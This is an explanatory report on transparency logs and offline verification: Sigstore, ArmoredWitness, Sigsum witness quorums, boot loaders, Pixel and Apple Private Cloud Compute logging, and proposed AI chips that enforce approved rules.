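NVIDIA signs with Rekor v2 by default so that it can monitor the log for misuse of its release identity. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that v1 has no way to search for that identity, so a monitor would have to read every entry. NVIDIA found that such a scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. Reading v2's tiles is about 100 times faster than fetching single entries from v1, so one machine can keep up with v2.

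However, AICR accepts entries from both versions, so someone who stole NVIDIA's release identity could log a malicious release in v1, where NVIDIA's monitor cannot keep up. To prevent this, verifiers would have to refuse v1 entries for releases made after NVIDIA switched to v2.

NVIDIA's own signing program can also fall back to v1 if its list of services is out of date, and it records a warning when it does. If it is using v2 and has no timestamp authority, it does not sign, because nobody could verify the resulting bundle.

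### When the site runs its own log

Some isolated sites create their own packages and cannot reach the public servers to sign them. Others do not want to publish the names of their staff or projects, which Fulcio's certificates would reveal in the log. NVIDIA's tool therefore lets a site use its own Fulcio and Rekor. The administrator gives the verifier a private trusted root, which the verifier uses alongside the public one. A package then passes if its signature is in either the public or the private log. NVIDIA still requires public logging for its own program, but the configuration files can be recorded in a log that nobody outside the site has seen.

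GitHub uses Sigstore's public servers for public repositories and its own Sigstore servers for private ones. The command that exports the trusted root outputs the keys for both sets of servers.

If a thief signs something with an engineer's stolen login, the security team can find the unexpected signature in the site's private log, just as a publisher could in a public one. The log also gives auditors a list of everything the site has signed. But it offers little protection against the people who run it, because they can issue certificates in any name, rewrite the log, and sign a new checkpoint for the altered tree.

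A log that only the site can read does not count as public, even though the verifier performs the same calculations as it would for a public log. A device that must convince outsiders that its owner follows certain rules cannot rely on a log the owner controls.

Outside witnesses could cosign a private log's checkpoints without seeing its entries. If the site later let an inspector read the whole log, the inspector could compare it with those checkpoints and detect any deleted entry. Until then, nobody outside the site could object to what it had approved.

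The site could also use the public log through a separate, connected computer. Staff would take a file's hash out of the isolated network, sign and log it on the connected computer, and bring back the bundle, while the file itself stayed secret. NVIDIA also supports signing with a long-lived key instead of a Fulcio certificate, in which case the public entry contains a key but no name. The key's owner could watch the public log for signatures they did not make. Outsiders would still need the file to learn what the site had approved, because a hash does not reveal the file's contents.

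## Boot loaders that refuse unlogged firmware

A Sigstore verifier runs on a computer that has already started, so anyone who controls the operating system can disable the verifier. A boot loader, the first program that a device runs from its storage, can check for proof of logging before the operating system starts. It must do this offline because the network is not yet working. ArmoredWitness, a small device that acts as a witness for public logs, runs only firmware stored with proof of logging. Two better-known systems, the stboot boot loader and Google's Pixel phones, still start software based on its signature alone.

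### A witness with its own firmware log

An ArmoredWitness sends the checkpoints it has cosigned to a server that publishes them. People who rely on these cosignatures need to know what software the device runs. Its makers therefore publish the source code and record every firmware release in a public log.

The firmware consists of three programs: the boot loader, an operating system and an "applet" that acts as a witness. A log entry, which the makers call a manifest, is a short signed text about one release of one program. According to the design document, ArmoredWitness' *Transparency*, each manifest gives the exact version of the source code, the compiler version, the build settings and the hash of the finished firmware. The makers provide a tool that uses this information to rebuild each new release and compare the hashes.

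The build settings include the public keys that the finished program will trust, so if the makers released an operating system that accepted firmware from a different log, monitors could see the change in the manifest. Applet manifests have one signature, while operating system manifests have two, made with different keys.

### The proof bundle and its checks

The device looks for updates only in its log. When it finds a newer applet or operating system, it assembles a proof bundle. ArmoredWitness' *Device Firmware Verification Tool* (2025) shows the bundle of an applet from the log for development releases:

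| Part of the bundle | Purpose | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Commits the log to its contents | A log of 50 entries |
| Manifest | Describes the release | An applet, built with version 1.22.0 of the compiler |
| Index | Gives the manifest's place in the log | 49, the last entry |
| Inclusion proof | Connects the manifest to the checkpoint | 3 hashes (96 bytes) |
| Firmware | The program itself | About 17 MB |

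Three hashes are enough here because the last entry is close to the root. They cover entry 48, entries 32 to 47, and entries 0 to 31.

Before the operating system writes an update to storage, it makes three checks:

1. The checkpoint has the right format and a valid signature from the expected log.
2. The manifest, index and inclusion proof lead to the root hash in the checkpoint.
3. The hash of the firmware matches the hash in the manifest.

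If any check fails, it rejects the update. The third check connects the proof to the file. Without it, an attacker could pair malicious firmware with another release's genuine manifest, much as in the Cosign flaw described earlier.

The device stores the bundle next to the firmware and uses it again at every start. The boot loader verifies the signatures and proof for the operating system, and starts the operating system only if they are valid. The operating system then does the same for the applet. These checks are necessary at every start because someone holding the device could bypass the update process by writing directly to its memory chip.

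### Old releases with valid proofs

A proof bundle stays valid after a newer release appears, so an attacker could carry out a rollback attack by installing an old release with a known flaw. The old release would pass all three checks with its original bundle.

ArmoredWitness counters rollback to older firmware by storing the highest firmware version that has started successfully. It keeps this number in the replay-protected memory block, a small area of the storage chip. The chip accepts a write to this area only with a code computed from a secret key, and it rejects copies of earlier writes. If the device has run version 12 and someone installs version 9, the signatures and proof for version 9 are valid, but the firmware compares its own version with the stored number and halts.

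The number rises only after a successful start, so a device can still return to the previous version if an update fails to start. The firmware that is starting makes the comparison itself, however, so a release from before the makers added this check would still run. The stored number also reflects only what this device has run. If the device stopped at version 9 and the makers fixed a serious flaw in version 12, an attacker can still install version 10 or 11.

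### The boot loader and the provisioning tool

The device can update its operating system and applet, but not its boot loader. The makers consider this a protection because no update can replace the program that makes the first check. But a mistake in the boot loader, similar to the missing comparisons in the Go command and Cosign, would remain until someone connected the device to a computer and rewrote the boot loader by hand.

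The boot loader also needs the log's public key, which an update cannot change either. The checkpoint format makes a planned key change easier. *tlog checkpoint* requires programs to ignore signatures they do not recognise, so the operator can sign each checkpoint with both the old key and the new one. Old devices keep working as long as the operator keeps signing with the old key, but this does not help if someone has stolen that key.

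No earlier program on the device checks whether the boot loader is in the log. The makers install it with a provisioning tool, which turns a blank board into a locked ArmoredWitness. The published version of the tool takes firmware only from the log, but the design document acknowledges that the makers could secretly have used another version. That version could install a malicious boot loader, which would accept unlogged firmware.

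The makers offer a separate verification tool so owners can check for this. The owner unplugs the device, moves a small switch on its underside and connects it to a computer. The tool takes a recovery program from the public log and loads it onto the device over USB. The device's storage then appears on the computer as a USB drive, and the tool copies all three programs and their bundles and checks them against the log. The installed firmware is not running at this point, so it cannot return false data. The process took 38 seconds in the published example. The owner still has to trust the computer and the copy of the tool.

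More seriously, none of the device's three checks requires cosignatures, although the device exists to provide them for other logs. The checkpoint in the published bundle has only the log's own signature. An attacker with the log's key and the firmware signing keys could make a false tree for a single device, and the device would accept it. The verification tool checks that each stored checkpoint is consistent with the current log, so it could expose the deception, but only if the owner runs it and it reaches the real log.

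### Sigsum

Sigsum requires cosignatures in its proofs because it assumes a very strong attacker. According to Möller's poster about the system, this attacker controls the signer's secret key, the servers that distribute the signed files, the log and its key, and a few of the witnesses. Even then, every signature that a verifier accepts should appear in the public log. Sigsum is meant to ensure that a key's owner can find out if an attacker uses the stolen key against users, but it does not prevent that use.

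A log entry consists of three values with a fixed length, 128 bytes in total:

| Value | Size | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | 32 bytes | What someone signed |
| Hash of the public key | 32 bytes | Whose key they used |
| Signature | 64 bytes | That the key's holder approved this checksum |

The checksum is the hash of the file's hash. Since the log accepts no free text, nobody can use it to publish illegal or abusive material that the operator could never delete.

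Such short entries also limit what monitors can learn. An ArmoredWitness manifest describes how to rebuild the firmware, while a Sigsum entry shows only that a certain key signed something. The key's owner can compare the entries with a list of their own releases and notice any signature they did not make. Outsiders need the file, or at least its hash, to know what the owner signed, so a signing authority that wants outside scrutiny has to publish the files as well.

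To get a proof, the signer submits the checksum and waits about ten seconds while the log collects cosignatures. Sigsum's *Getting started* explains how to verify the proof without a network connection. The verifier hashes the file twice to get the checksum, checks the signer's signature, and combines the checksum, the hash of the signer's key and the signature into a log entry. It then checks the inclusion proof, the log's signature and the cosignatures.

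The proof file in Möller's example contains the key's hash and the signature, but not the checksum. To reconstruct the entry, the verifier has to calculate the checksum from the file it is about to accept. This makes it hard to repeat Cosign's mistake of accepting a genuine entry for the wrong file.

### A quorum of three out of five

A Sigsum trust policy is a short text file. One with five witnesses, called A to E here, would look like this, with real keys in place of the words in brackets:

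```
log      (log's public key)
witness  A (public key)
witness  B (public key)
witness  C (public key)
witness  D (public key)
witness  E (public key)
group    quorum-rule 3 A B C D E
quorum   quorum-rule
```

The last two lines require cosignatures from any three of the five witnesses. Suppose an attacker has the signer's and the log's keys and wants a device to accept malicious firmware that the monitors never see. The attacker must create a false tree containing the firmware and get three witnesses to cosign it.

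If all five witnesses have already cosigned the tree that the monitors read, the honest ones will refuse a tree that contradicts it. The attacker then needs three dishonest witnesses. An honest update also needs three cosignatures, so two witnesses can be offline without blocking it, but three cannot. A higher quorum makes the device harder to fool but updates easier to block:

| Cosignatures required, out of five | Dishonest witnesses needed to fool the device | Unavailable witnesses needed to block an update |
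|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The middle column applies when the honest witnesses and the monitors see the same log. An attacker who controls the log can show different trees to different witnesses, and may then need only one dishonest witness. Suppose C is dishonest and signs both trees, while the attacker shows the true tree to A and B and the false tree to D and E. The device receives cosignatures from C, D and E, and the monitors receive them from A, B and C. D and E have followed the rules, because each has seen only one version of the log.

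A monitor can prevent this by requiring more cosignatures than the device does. By the formula given earlier, it needs four to withstand one dishonest witness and all five to withstand two. If it accepts only three, its operator may still become suspicious over time, because D and E can no longer cosign the true tree and will appear to have gone offline permanently. Anyone who obtains the checkpoints that D and E did cosign can prove that the log operator signed two contradictory trees.

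Witnesses have to be available when the signer releases an update, but not when a device checks it. If each of the five is reachable 95% of the time, independently of the others, at least three are reachable 99.9% of the time, and all five only 77%. A signer who cannot get enough cosignatures can usually try again later. Permanent closures are a greater danger if nobody can change a device's policy, because the device could never accept another update once three of its witnesses had shut down.

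### Whose witnesses count as independent

These calculations count witnesses, but an attacker might control several of them through one organisation. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the first policy for everyday use that comes with Sigsum's tools. Its three witnesses are run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis, which all have the same parent company. Rudberg calls this a weakness. Glasklar Teknik and Mullvad VPN also run the policy's two logs. If the parent company were willing to cheat, or a court could force it to, the number of witnesses would offer little protection. Rudberg expects later policies to include more independent witnesses.

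The Sigsum project does not change a policy after releasing it. New witnesses go into a new policy with a new name, so a proof that passes under the old policy will continue to pass. A device can therefore refer to a policy by name without the rule changing, but it does not benefit from better witnesses until somebody gives it the new policy.

Sigsum's tools also look for policies in a folder on the computer, and a file there overrides a built-in policy of the same name. An attacker who can write to that folder could therefore list their own log and witnesses under a familiar name. For this reason, Sigsum lists the policy's integrity among the things that security depends on, along with the witnesses and a working monitor. A boot loader should have its policy built in or kept in storage that the operating system cannot alter.

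Sigsum signs everything with Ed25519, an elliptic-curve scheme that a large quantum computer could break. This is a risk for a device with a fixed policy and a long working life, because anyone able to forge Ed25519 signatures could produce the signer's signature, the checkpoint and all the cosignatures.

### A common format for offline proofs

ArmoredWitness and Sigsum store almost the same information in different file formats, so each needs its own code to read its proofs. C2SP, a project that publishes shared specifications for cryptography, has a common format called tlog-proof. *proof* (2026), a package for the Go programming language, implements it with four fields:

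- the entry's number in the log;
- the hashes of the inclusion proof;
- the signed checkpoint, which can also contain cosignatures;
- optional extra data for a particular application.

The format has no separate field for the log entry. The verifier must derive the entry from the file, as with Sigsum, or get it another way, such as from the extra data. The format also excludes the trust policy, and the device should not accept one that arrives with a proof.

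A boot loader also needs code that can run in its limited environment. Many boot loaders are written in C, but Sigsum's command-line tools are written in Go. By May 2026 the Sigsum team had released version 1.0.0 of a C library.

### boot-transparency

A signed and logged operating system may still be unsuitable for a particular computer, for instance because it is too old. The boot-transparency project, a Go library for boot loaders and kernel update tools, lets the owner set further conditions. The documentation of boot-transparency (2026) gives an example with two files, a Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and the initial ramdisk that the kernel needs while starting. The computer may start them only if all of these conditions hold:

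- The kernel is newer than a stated version.
- It has a certain protection against memory attacks switched on.
- Neither file is "tainted", a Linux term that covers, among other things, the use of unsupported modules.
- Two named signers have both approved these claims.
- The claims are in a Sigsum log, and at least one of two witnesses has cosigned the checkpoint.

The boot loader receives a proof bundle containing the claims, their signatures and the proof of logging. It uses the inclusion proof from the bundle when offline, but can fetch a fresh one from the log if it has a network connection. It then hashes the kernel and the ramdisk, compares the results with the hashes in the claims, and checks the claims against the owner's conditions.

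The library requires a quorum of signers, so that one stolen signing key is not enough to approve a malicious kernel, and a quorum of witnesses, which makes it harder to hide an approval from monitors. In the example, an attacker would need both signing keys and the log's key, but only one dishonest witness. The example uses a test log, and a real deployment should require more witnesses.

The boot loader checks only that the required signers have claimed the memory protection is on. It does not inspect the kernel to confirm this, so someone else has to obtain the kernel and test the claim. Because the claim is in a public log, a false one leaves lasting evidence against the people who signed it.

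The minimum kernel version also gives some protection against rollback and needs no special memory. Unlike ArmoredWitness's stored number, it does not rise automatically, so the owner has to change the policy whenever a serious flaw makes an older version unsafe.

In January 2026, the library's documentation warned that the repository contained "incomplete and non-working code". The example is better read as a design for a boot policy than as evidence that one works in practice.

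### stboot still checks only signatures

The System Transparency project makes software for starting servers securely. Its boot loader, stboot, can download an operating system, verify its signatures and start it. The project is closely linked to Sigsum, since System Transparency's website also publishes the key that signs Sigsum's C library. Stboot might therefore seem an obvious place to require proof of logging.

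stboot does not appear to require proof that an operating system was publicly logged. The documentation for version 0.5.2 of its policy package, *trust* (2025), shows only two settings, which control how many signatures an operating system needs and how stboot obtains it. There is no setting for a log key, witness keys or a quorum of witnesses. An attacker with enough signing keys could start an unlogged operating system on one server, and the owners of those keys might never find out.

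System Transparency's *Releases of stboot* lists a Sigsum-compatible signature format among the expected changes. There is no sign that the project has since made proofs of logging compulsory. Even with a compatible format, stboot would still need a rule to reject files without a proof and a policy specifying which logs and witnesses to trust.

### Pixel phones

Google keeps a public log of the operating system images for its Pixel phones, starting with the Pixel 6. Each entry contains the release's name and a hash that represents its contents. In the main example in Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency*, an attacker modifies an image and signs it with Google's key. Anyone who checks the log will find the image missing and know not to trust it.

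A Pixel phone does not check the log when it starts. Android Verified Boot checks the software's signature and hash, so an image signed with a stolen Google key would pass. Google wrote in its blog post *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023) that most owners would never need to check the log because Verified Boot already has several safeguards, but those safeguards do not cover the attack in Google's example.

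To check whether a Pixel phone is running a logged release, the owner has to connect it to a computer with internet access. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* describes a program that reads the release name and the hash from the phone, looks for them in the log and prints either "OK" or "FAILURE". Malicious software on the phone could report the values of a genuine release. Google recommends a fuller procedure to people who want the highest confidence. The ArmoredWitness tool avoids such false reports by reading the device's storage while the installed firmware is not running.

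Since the check is voluntary, an attacker has no reason to log a malicious image, and if the victim does not check, nobody will notice that the image is missing from the log.

Google extended its logging in 2026 but did not add such a rule. According to Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust*, its production Android apps released after 1 May 2026 have log entries, as do system modules that it updates separately from the rest of Android. Google calls unlogged versions "detectable" and provides tools for finding them, but it does not say that phones will refuse to install or run them.

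The company also announced a feature called Android OS verification for Android 17, starting with Pixel phones. Liderman (2026), in *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026*, writes that it helps owners verify that they have an official, widely distributed version of Android. It had not launched by 25 June, when Android Authority's *Here's your most detailed look yet at how Android 17 OS verification* (2026) described a trial of a preview version:

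1. The owner opens a Google web page on a second device that they already trust.
2. The owner scans a code on that page with the phone.
3. The second device shows whether the phone's boot loader and Android version appear genuine.
4. The owner compares a hash on the second device with the one on the phone.

The trial used a beta version of Android, which the web page marked as "not widely used". Such a warning could expose a backdoored release that Google had signed and logged but sent to only one person. The log alone would not show how many phones had received it. But the feature only informs owners, who must start the check themselves and decide what to do about the result.

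## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: phones that send data only to logged AI servers

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers handle AI tasks too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Before one of these devices sends a request, it checks that the server is running software listed in a public log. If the check fails, the device sends that server nothing. Unlike Google's Android OS verification, this check runs automatically.

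In the earlier systems, a device checks a file before installing or running it. PCC's software runs on a server in a data centre, so the phone can only decide whether to send the user's data there. The server therefore has to supply the proof of logging, and the phone withholds the data if it doesn't.

A server can't process a request without reading it, so unlike in some messaging services, the data can't stay encrypted all the way through. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post that introduced the design, describes how a provider may promise not to store what users send, but a later version of its software may start storing it by mistake. Outside researchers normally have no way to detect this.

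### One request, step by step

The server's proof is an attestation, a signed statement of what software it is running. The statement contains measurements, which are hashes of the code that the server has loaded. Suppose a user asks an iPhone to summarise a note:

1. **Certificate.** Before the server goes into service, Apple inspects its hardware and issues a certificate for keys rooted in its Secure Enclave, a separate security processor.
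2. **Boot.** The server runs only code on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that particular machine. The Secure Enclave loads the list, and nobody can change it while the server is running.
3. **Attestation.** The server produces a signed statement of its measurements, tied to a public key. Nobody can copy the matching secret key out of the Secure Enclave.
4. **Selection.** The phone asks for a server. A load balancer, which spreads work across the data centre, offers a small group of servers that are likely to be free.
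5. **Check.** The phone verifies the certificates and attestations, and checks that the measurements match a release in the public log.
6. **Encryption.** The phone encrypts the note, then encrypts the key to it for each server that passed the check.
7. **Answer.** One of those servers decrypts the note, returns the summary and deletes the data.

Load balancers and other equipment in the data centre pass the note along but have no key to read it.

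The attestation in the third step must be tied to the server's public key. Otherwise, a malicious server could pair its own key with a genuine server's attestation, and the phone would encrypt the note for the wrong machine. AI Engineer's *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, based on a talk by Jonathan Mortensen, makes this point about attestation in general. When the key is part of the evidence, copying the attestation doesn't help an attacker, because only the genuine server can decrypt what the phone sends.

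On the user's device, a background program called `privatecloudcomputed` enforces the check against the log. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the relevant software on Macs and an iPhone and found that it uses Apple's published protocol. They also found that the devices sent notes and emails to PCC for summarising but did proofreading locally, without telling the user where each task ran.

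Apple has less reason to let this check fail open than Google does with Chrome's check. A phone needs a connection to use PCC, so it doesn't have to rely on old evidence for months. If the phone finds no acceptable server, the user goes without a summary but can still use the phone.

### Stopping attackers from picking out one user

Apple tries to stop an attacker who secretly controls a few servers from steering a particular person's requests to them. It does this by hiding who sent each request. Requests go through a relay run by another company (Cloudflare, according to Mortensen), which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. The phone also attaches a single-use token showing that the request comes from an eligible device. A technique called blind signatures prevents Apple from linking the token to the user who obtained it. An attacker who can't recognise the victim's requests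 has to compromise many servers to have a good chance of receiving the victim's data.

Dittmar and colleagues tested the tokens and found the servers more lenient than Apple had documented. Tokens copied from another Mac worked, and a single-use token worked between two and five times. The servers also accepted a related credential with an invalid signature. Apple's published source code contains a check for this, but it appears to have been switched off. These faults affect who can use the service and do not bypass the check against the log. They are still a reason not to assume that a running server behaves as its published source code specifies.

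### What outsiders can inspect

Apple promises to publish the software image of every production release, including the operating system and applications. Researchers can hash an image and compare the result with the measurements in the log. Apple also publishes the boot loader and the Secure Enclave's firmware unencrypted, which it had not done for any earlier product.

In October 2024 Apple also released a Virtual Research Environment, which runs the server software, with small changes, on an ordinary Mac. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can use it to list the releases in the log, verify the log's consistency, download and start a release, and modify the software to study it. They can also read the source code of certain security components under a limited-use licence. Apple pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws and up to $100,000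 for a way to run code that the attestation does not cover. A researcher at Sentry used the environment to find a flaw in the server software and received $150,000, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026).

Phones can accept a release before Apple publishes its image. Apple must publish the image within 90 days of the release entering the log, or when the relevant software updates become available, if that is sooner. Suppose Apple logs a release on 1 March and publishes the image on 30 May. Between those dates, phones can send data to servers running the release, although researchers have only its hash. If the release stores requests, researchers cannot discover this until Apple publishes the image. Apple could not then deny having approved the release or substitute a harmless image, because the hash would not match. If Apple never published the image, people could see from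 the log that it had broken its promise. The log therefore discourages Apple from approving a bad release, but it does not ensure that anyone has examined a release before it handles personal data.

PCC images are hard to examine. Dittmar and colleagues report that PCC has no reproducible builds, so researchers cannot confirm that the published source code produced the published image. They have to analyse compiled programs, from which Apple has removed internal names that would make the code easier to follow. By contrast, anyone can rebuild a Go toolchain or an ArmoredWitness release from source and compare the hashes.

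### Approved software that keeps a copy

An attestation identifies a program but doesn't show how it behaves. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) tests what could follow from this in Apple Reference Image, a feature that helps people show that a photograph came from a genuine iPhone camera. The phone sends the camera's raw data to PCC, which verifies it and turns it into an ordinary JPEG.

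Husain and Nguyen wrote two small server programs instead of using Apple's servers. They put the hashes of both in a simulated log and gave each a valid simulated attestation. Both programs processed a photograph. The first kept nothing, while the second kept a gradient, a set of numbers used to train an AI model on the photograph.

Each program received 27 photographs. Both passed every check and returned identical files, so the client could not tell from the results that one had kept anything. Yet the gradient, about 48 kilobytes, was enough to reconstruct the 64-by-64-pixel version of the photograph that the model had received, almost without error.

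This result was nearly certain from the set-up, since the researchers had approved both programs themselves. They stress that it is not evidence that Apple learns from users' photographs. If Apple released such a program, its software image would become public and researchers could find the extra code. The experiment is more useful for showing how much depends on that inspection, because the phone's own check would not distinguish the two programs.

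Husain and Nguyen recommend restricting what a server can store and send out. PCC already does some of this. The server allows only specified logs and metrics to leave, and it discards the encryption keys for its data storage at every restart, so anything left there becomes unreadable. A hidden copy would have to get around these limits. But the limits are part of the software that Apple approves, so a new release could loosen them, and a researcher would again have to notice the change.

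### What users have to take on trust

The measurements are only as reliable as the hardware that reports them. Before issuing a server's certificate, Apple takes high-resolution images of its components, seals the server, and inspects it again in the data centre. An outside observer watches the process. Mortensen points out that the keys would be worthless as evidence if Apple generated them insecurely or gave many machines the same one. He has no evidence that Apple did either, but a phone couldn't detect it. Apple has commissioned an independent audit of its controls over this process, which gives users some assurance, but a phone can't verify it.

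Apple also writes the iPhone software that performs the check. A government that could force Apple to sign a special update for one iPhone, as the FBI tried to do in 2016, could have the check removed along with the phone's other protections.

No independent witness appears to cosign the log. Without witness cosignatures, a split view, in which different parties see different versions of the log, remains possible. In the Hacker News discussion *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, the commenter kfreds welcomed the tools Apple released in 2024 but hoped Apple would add these cosignatures.

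Showing phones a false tree would require control of both Apple's software approval and the log's signing key, so the most plausible attacker is Apple itself or someone able to coerce it. The relay and the anonymous tokens would make it hard for such an attacker to choose which phones to deceive, and showing the false tree to many users would increase the chance that a researcher saw it too. This protection is useful but less certain than an honest witness's refusal to sign.

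Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* that attestation alone is not enough, because two log servers can each run the expected software and pass every check while containing different entries. Their system, CORDE, records what an AI service discloses about its users. The log runs inside protected hardware, where it generates a key pair whose public key identifies the log. The AI server reports which log it writes to, and users later read the log with the same key, so the provider cannot show them a different one. In a test with an AI agent that often called outside services, recording each disclosure before sending the data added 0.44% to task time.

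A software log could work similarly if phones and researchers all used the same key. Users would then rely on the hardware's maker instead of witnesses. If the log ran on Apple's own chips, they would again be relying on Apple.

### The expansion to Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google's servers, for tasks such as complex reasoning and AI agents that use other software. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that it keeps complete control over the software, and that its devices will trust only what it has approved. The hardware, however, now comes from several companies. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, describe the main parts for Google:

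| Component | Role |
|---|---|
| Intel processors with TDX | Isolate a virtual machine from other software on the same server |
| NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs with Confidential Computing | Protect the data while the AI model processes it |
| Google's Titan chip | Helps ensure the integrity of the hardware and the boot process |

Cloud companies already sell this kind of isolation as confidential computing. Apple does not rely on it alone, since an attacker who controls the rest of the server might still be able to extract data. It therefore requires everything from the firmware to the applications to be open to inspection. Apple and Google have built an open-source version of the host software, which runs beneath the isolated virtual machines, so that outsiders can examine it.

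The expansion also adds a second append-only record, a ledger Apple keeps of all the Google Cloud hardware that belongs to PCC, to reduce the risk of supply-chain tampering. The software log can show that a server runs an approved release, but a modified machine might report the right measurements while leaking data. If only machines in the ledger can join the service, an attacker has to get the modified machine listed, and the entry then remains as evidence. Apple's announcement does not explain who can read the ledger or whether phones check it.

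For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires attestation based on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the hardware whose signature the rest of the evidence depends on. If a component's evidence came from both Intel and Google hardware, an attacker who extracted a signing key from the Intel processor could forge Intel's part of the evidence but would still need to defeat Google's. On Apple's own servers, all the evidence depends on Apple's hardware.

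Husain and Nguyen note that the new arrangement also means trusting more companies, firmware and supply chains. Forging the evidence becomes harder because it requires two failures, but stealing data may become easier, since a single flaw in any component that handles unencrypted data could be enough.

These protections were not all in place at the start. Apple wrote that PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview, and it is unclear whether the rollout is complete. In July, MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026) reported that iPhones would ask for consent before sending anything to Google Cloud.

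Apple also promised more technical detail in its security guide and access to live servers in a research mode, which would let outsiders study more than a simulation. *Change record* (2026), by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published terms, dates one revision of the guide to 7 July and another change to 14 August. The July table of contents, as ConductAtlas recorded it, lists appendices on the contents of an attestation and on the protocol for communicating with the log, but no section on Google Cloud.

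### What carries over to a chip with no network

An isolated AI chip could reuse much of PCC's system for identifying software, but PCC's enforcement depends on a phone that can use another server or send no data.

| Part of PCC | On a chip with no network |
|---|---|
| The hardware measures the software it loads | Works |
| The verifier checks that the measurements are in the log | Works if the chip holds the log's key and the proof arrives with the software |
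| The hardware signs an attestation | Works, but someone has to carry the statement to a verifier |
| The phone withholds data from a server that fails | Does not work if the chip's owner already has the data |
| The relay and tokens hide who is asking | Offers little on a site with one known owner |

PCC protects users from the company that runs the server, and the users' own phones enforce that protection. With an isolated chip, the check may be meant to restrain the chip's owner. In that case, no independent device stands between the owner and the chip, so the chip itself has to reject signatures that lack proof of public logging, as in the proposals for chips that enforce rules on themselves.

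An outside party, such as a company that supplies an AI model, could keep some of the phone's leverage by withholding something other than user data. The company could encrypt its model for the chip's attested key, so that only a chip running logged software could decrypt it. Somebody could carry the attestation out and the encrypted model back in on a memory stick. This works only if the owner does not already have the model in usable form and the chip's software prevents the owner from copying out the decrypted model.

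Carrying attestations by hand adds a delay, so the chip's owner could hand over an old one from when the chip ran approved software. An inspector can prevent this by bringing a fresh random number for the chip to include in the attestation it signs, but the attestation still covers only the software running at that moment. An inspector who visits twice a year learns what the chip was running on only those two days, while a phone can check a server whenever it has data to send.

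## AI chips that accept only approved rules: what has been proposed

Several researchers have proposed AI chips that enforce rules on their owners, even at sites with no network connection. These chips would check signatures to distinguish genuine rules from false ones. None of the proposed procedures for accepting new rules or licences also requires proof of public logging.

### Programs that carry a proof

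Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose hardware that runs only proof-carrying code, meaning programs that come with a mathematical proof that they comply with a formal specification. George Necula introduced the idea in a 1998 thesis for much simpler properties. A chip of this kind would already hold the specification and a proof checker, and would handle a new program as follows:

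1. The program arrives together with its proof.
2. The proof checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic, and that the conclusion is "this program satisfies the specification".
3. If the proof is valid, the chip runs the program. Otherwise it refuses.
4. The chip remembers which programs have passed, so it checks each one only once.

Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy. Tegmark and Omohundro note that a checker for the proof language Metamath takes only 300 lines of Python. They would let AI write the program and the proof, but not the checker. People would then have to understand only the checker and the specification, however complicated the program was.

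The scheme suits ordinary software better than today's AI models. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful programs of this kind will generally not be neural networks, because language models are too messy to verify. A person or another AI would first have to turn what a network has learned into conventional code.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) adds a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. Proving that the system meets a specification such as "do not cause injury" requires this model to connect the system's outputs with what happens to people. The paper also accepts weaker guarantees than a full proof, such as an upper limit on the probability of a violation. A chip enforcing such a guarantee would have to accept a world model too, and an overoptimistic model could let a dangerous system pass.

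### Whoever approves the specification holds the power

Suppose a chip's specification prohibits training any model with more than 10^26 operations, and someone who controls the approval process replaces it with "the program either stops or does not stop". Every program satisfies the new specification, and the proof takes one line. The chip would therefore run any program, even though it checks proofs correctly.

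Changing the proof checker would work just as well, because a checker with a hidden exception could accept a false proof however strict the specification was. Whoever controls the specification could also issue one that no program can satisfy, which would shut down every chip that accepted it.

Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to write the specifications with AI assistance, and society to agree on the safety standards. They also describe "provable meta-contracts", which are rules for changing other rules, such as a voting procedure. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the criteria for acceptable risk should ideally come from "collective deliberation". A chip can only check signatures from the people who were supposed to take part, because it cannot observe the deliberation itself.

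Public logging could be unusually useful here, because a short specification and a checker of a few hundred lines are much easier to examine than Apple's compiled server images. Anyone reading the log would notice a specification that permits everything, but subtler mistakes would be harder to find. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that nobody yet knows how to specify "Don't harm humans" formally, and suggest starting with simpler requirements, such as keeping anyone without valid credentials out of a computer.

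### The flexHEG design

The most detailed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which grew out of an idea by David Dalrymple. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way for rival states to verify one another's AI development without revealing secrets. In most of the paper's examples, the chip enforces rules about things it can measure, such as how much computation went into training a model, rather than checking a general proof of safety.

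Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a **guarantee processor**, a smaller processor with access to the data and instructions going in and out. It could sign statements about what the chip has done and block work that breaks the rules. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour putting it directly on the path that all data must take. One option is to modify the network interface controller, which connects the chip to the rest of the data centre. The guarantee processor could then work without relying on the AI chip's internal design.

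It could recompute a random sample of the chip's calculations, though not all of them, and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to check the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

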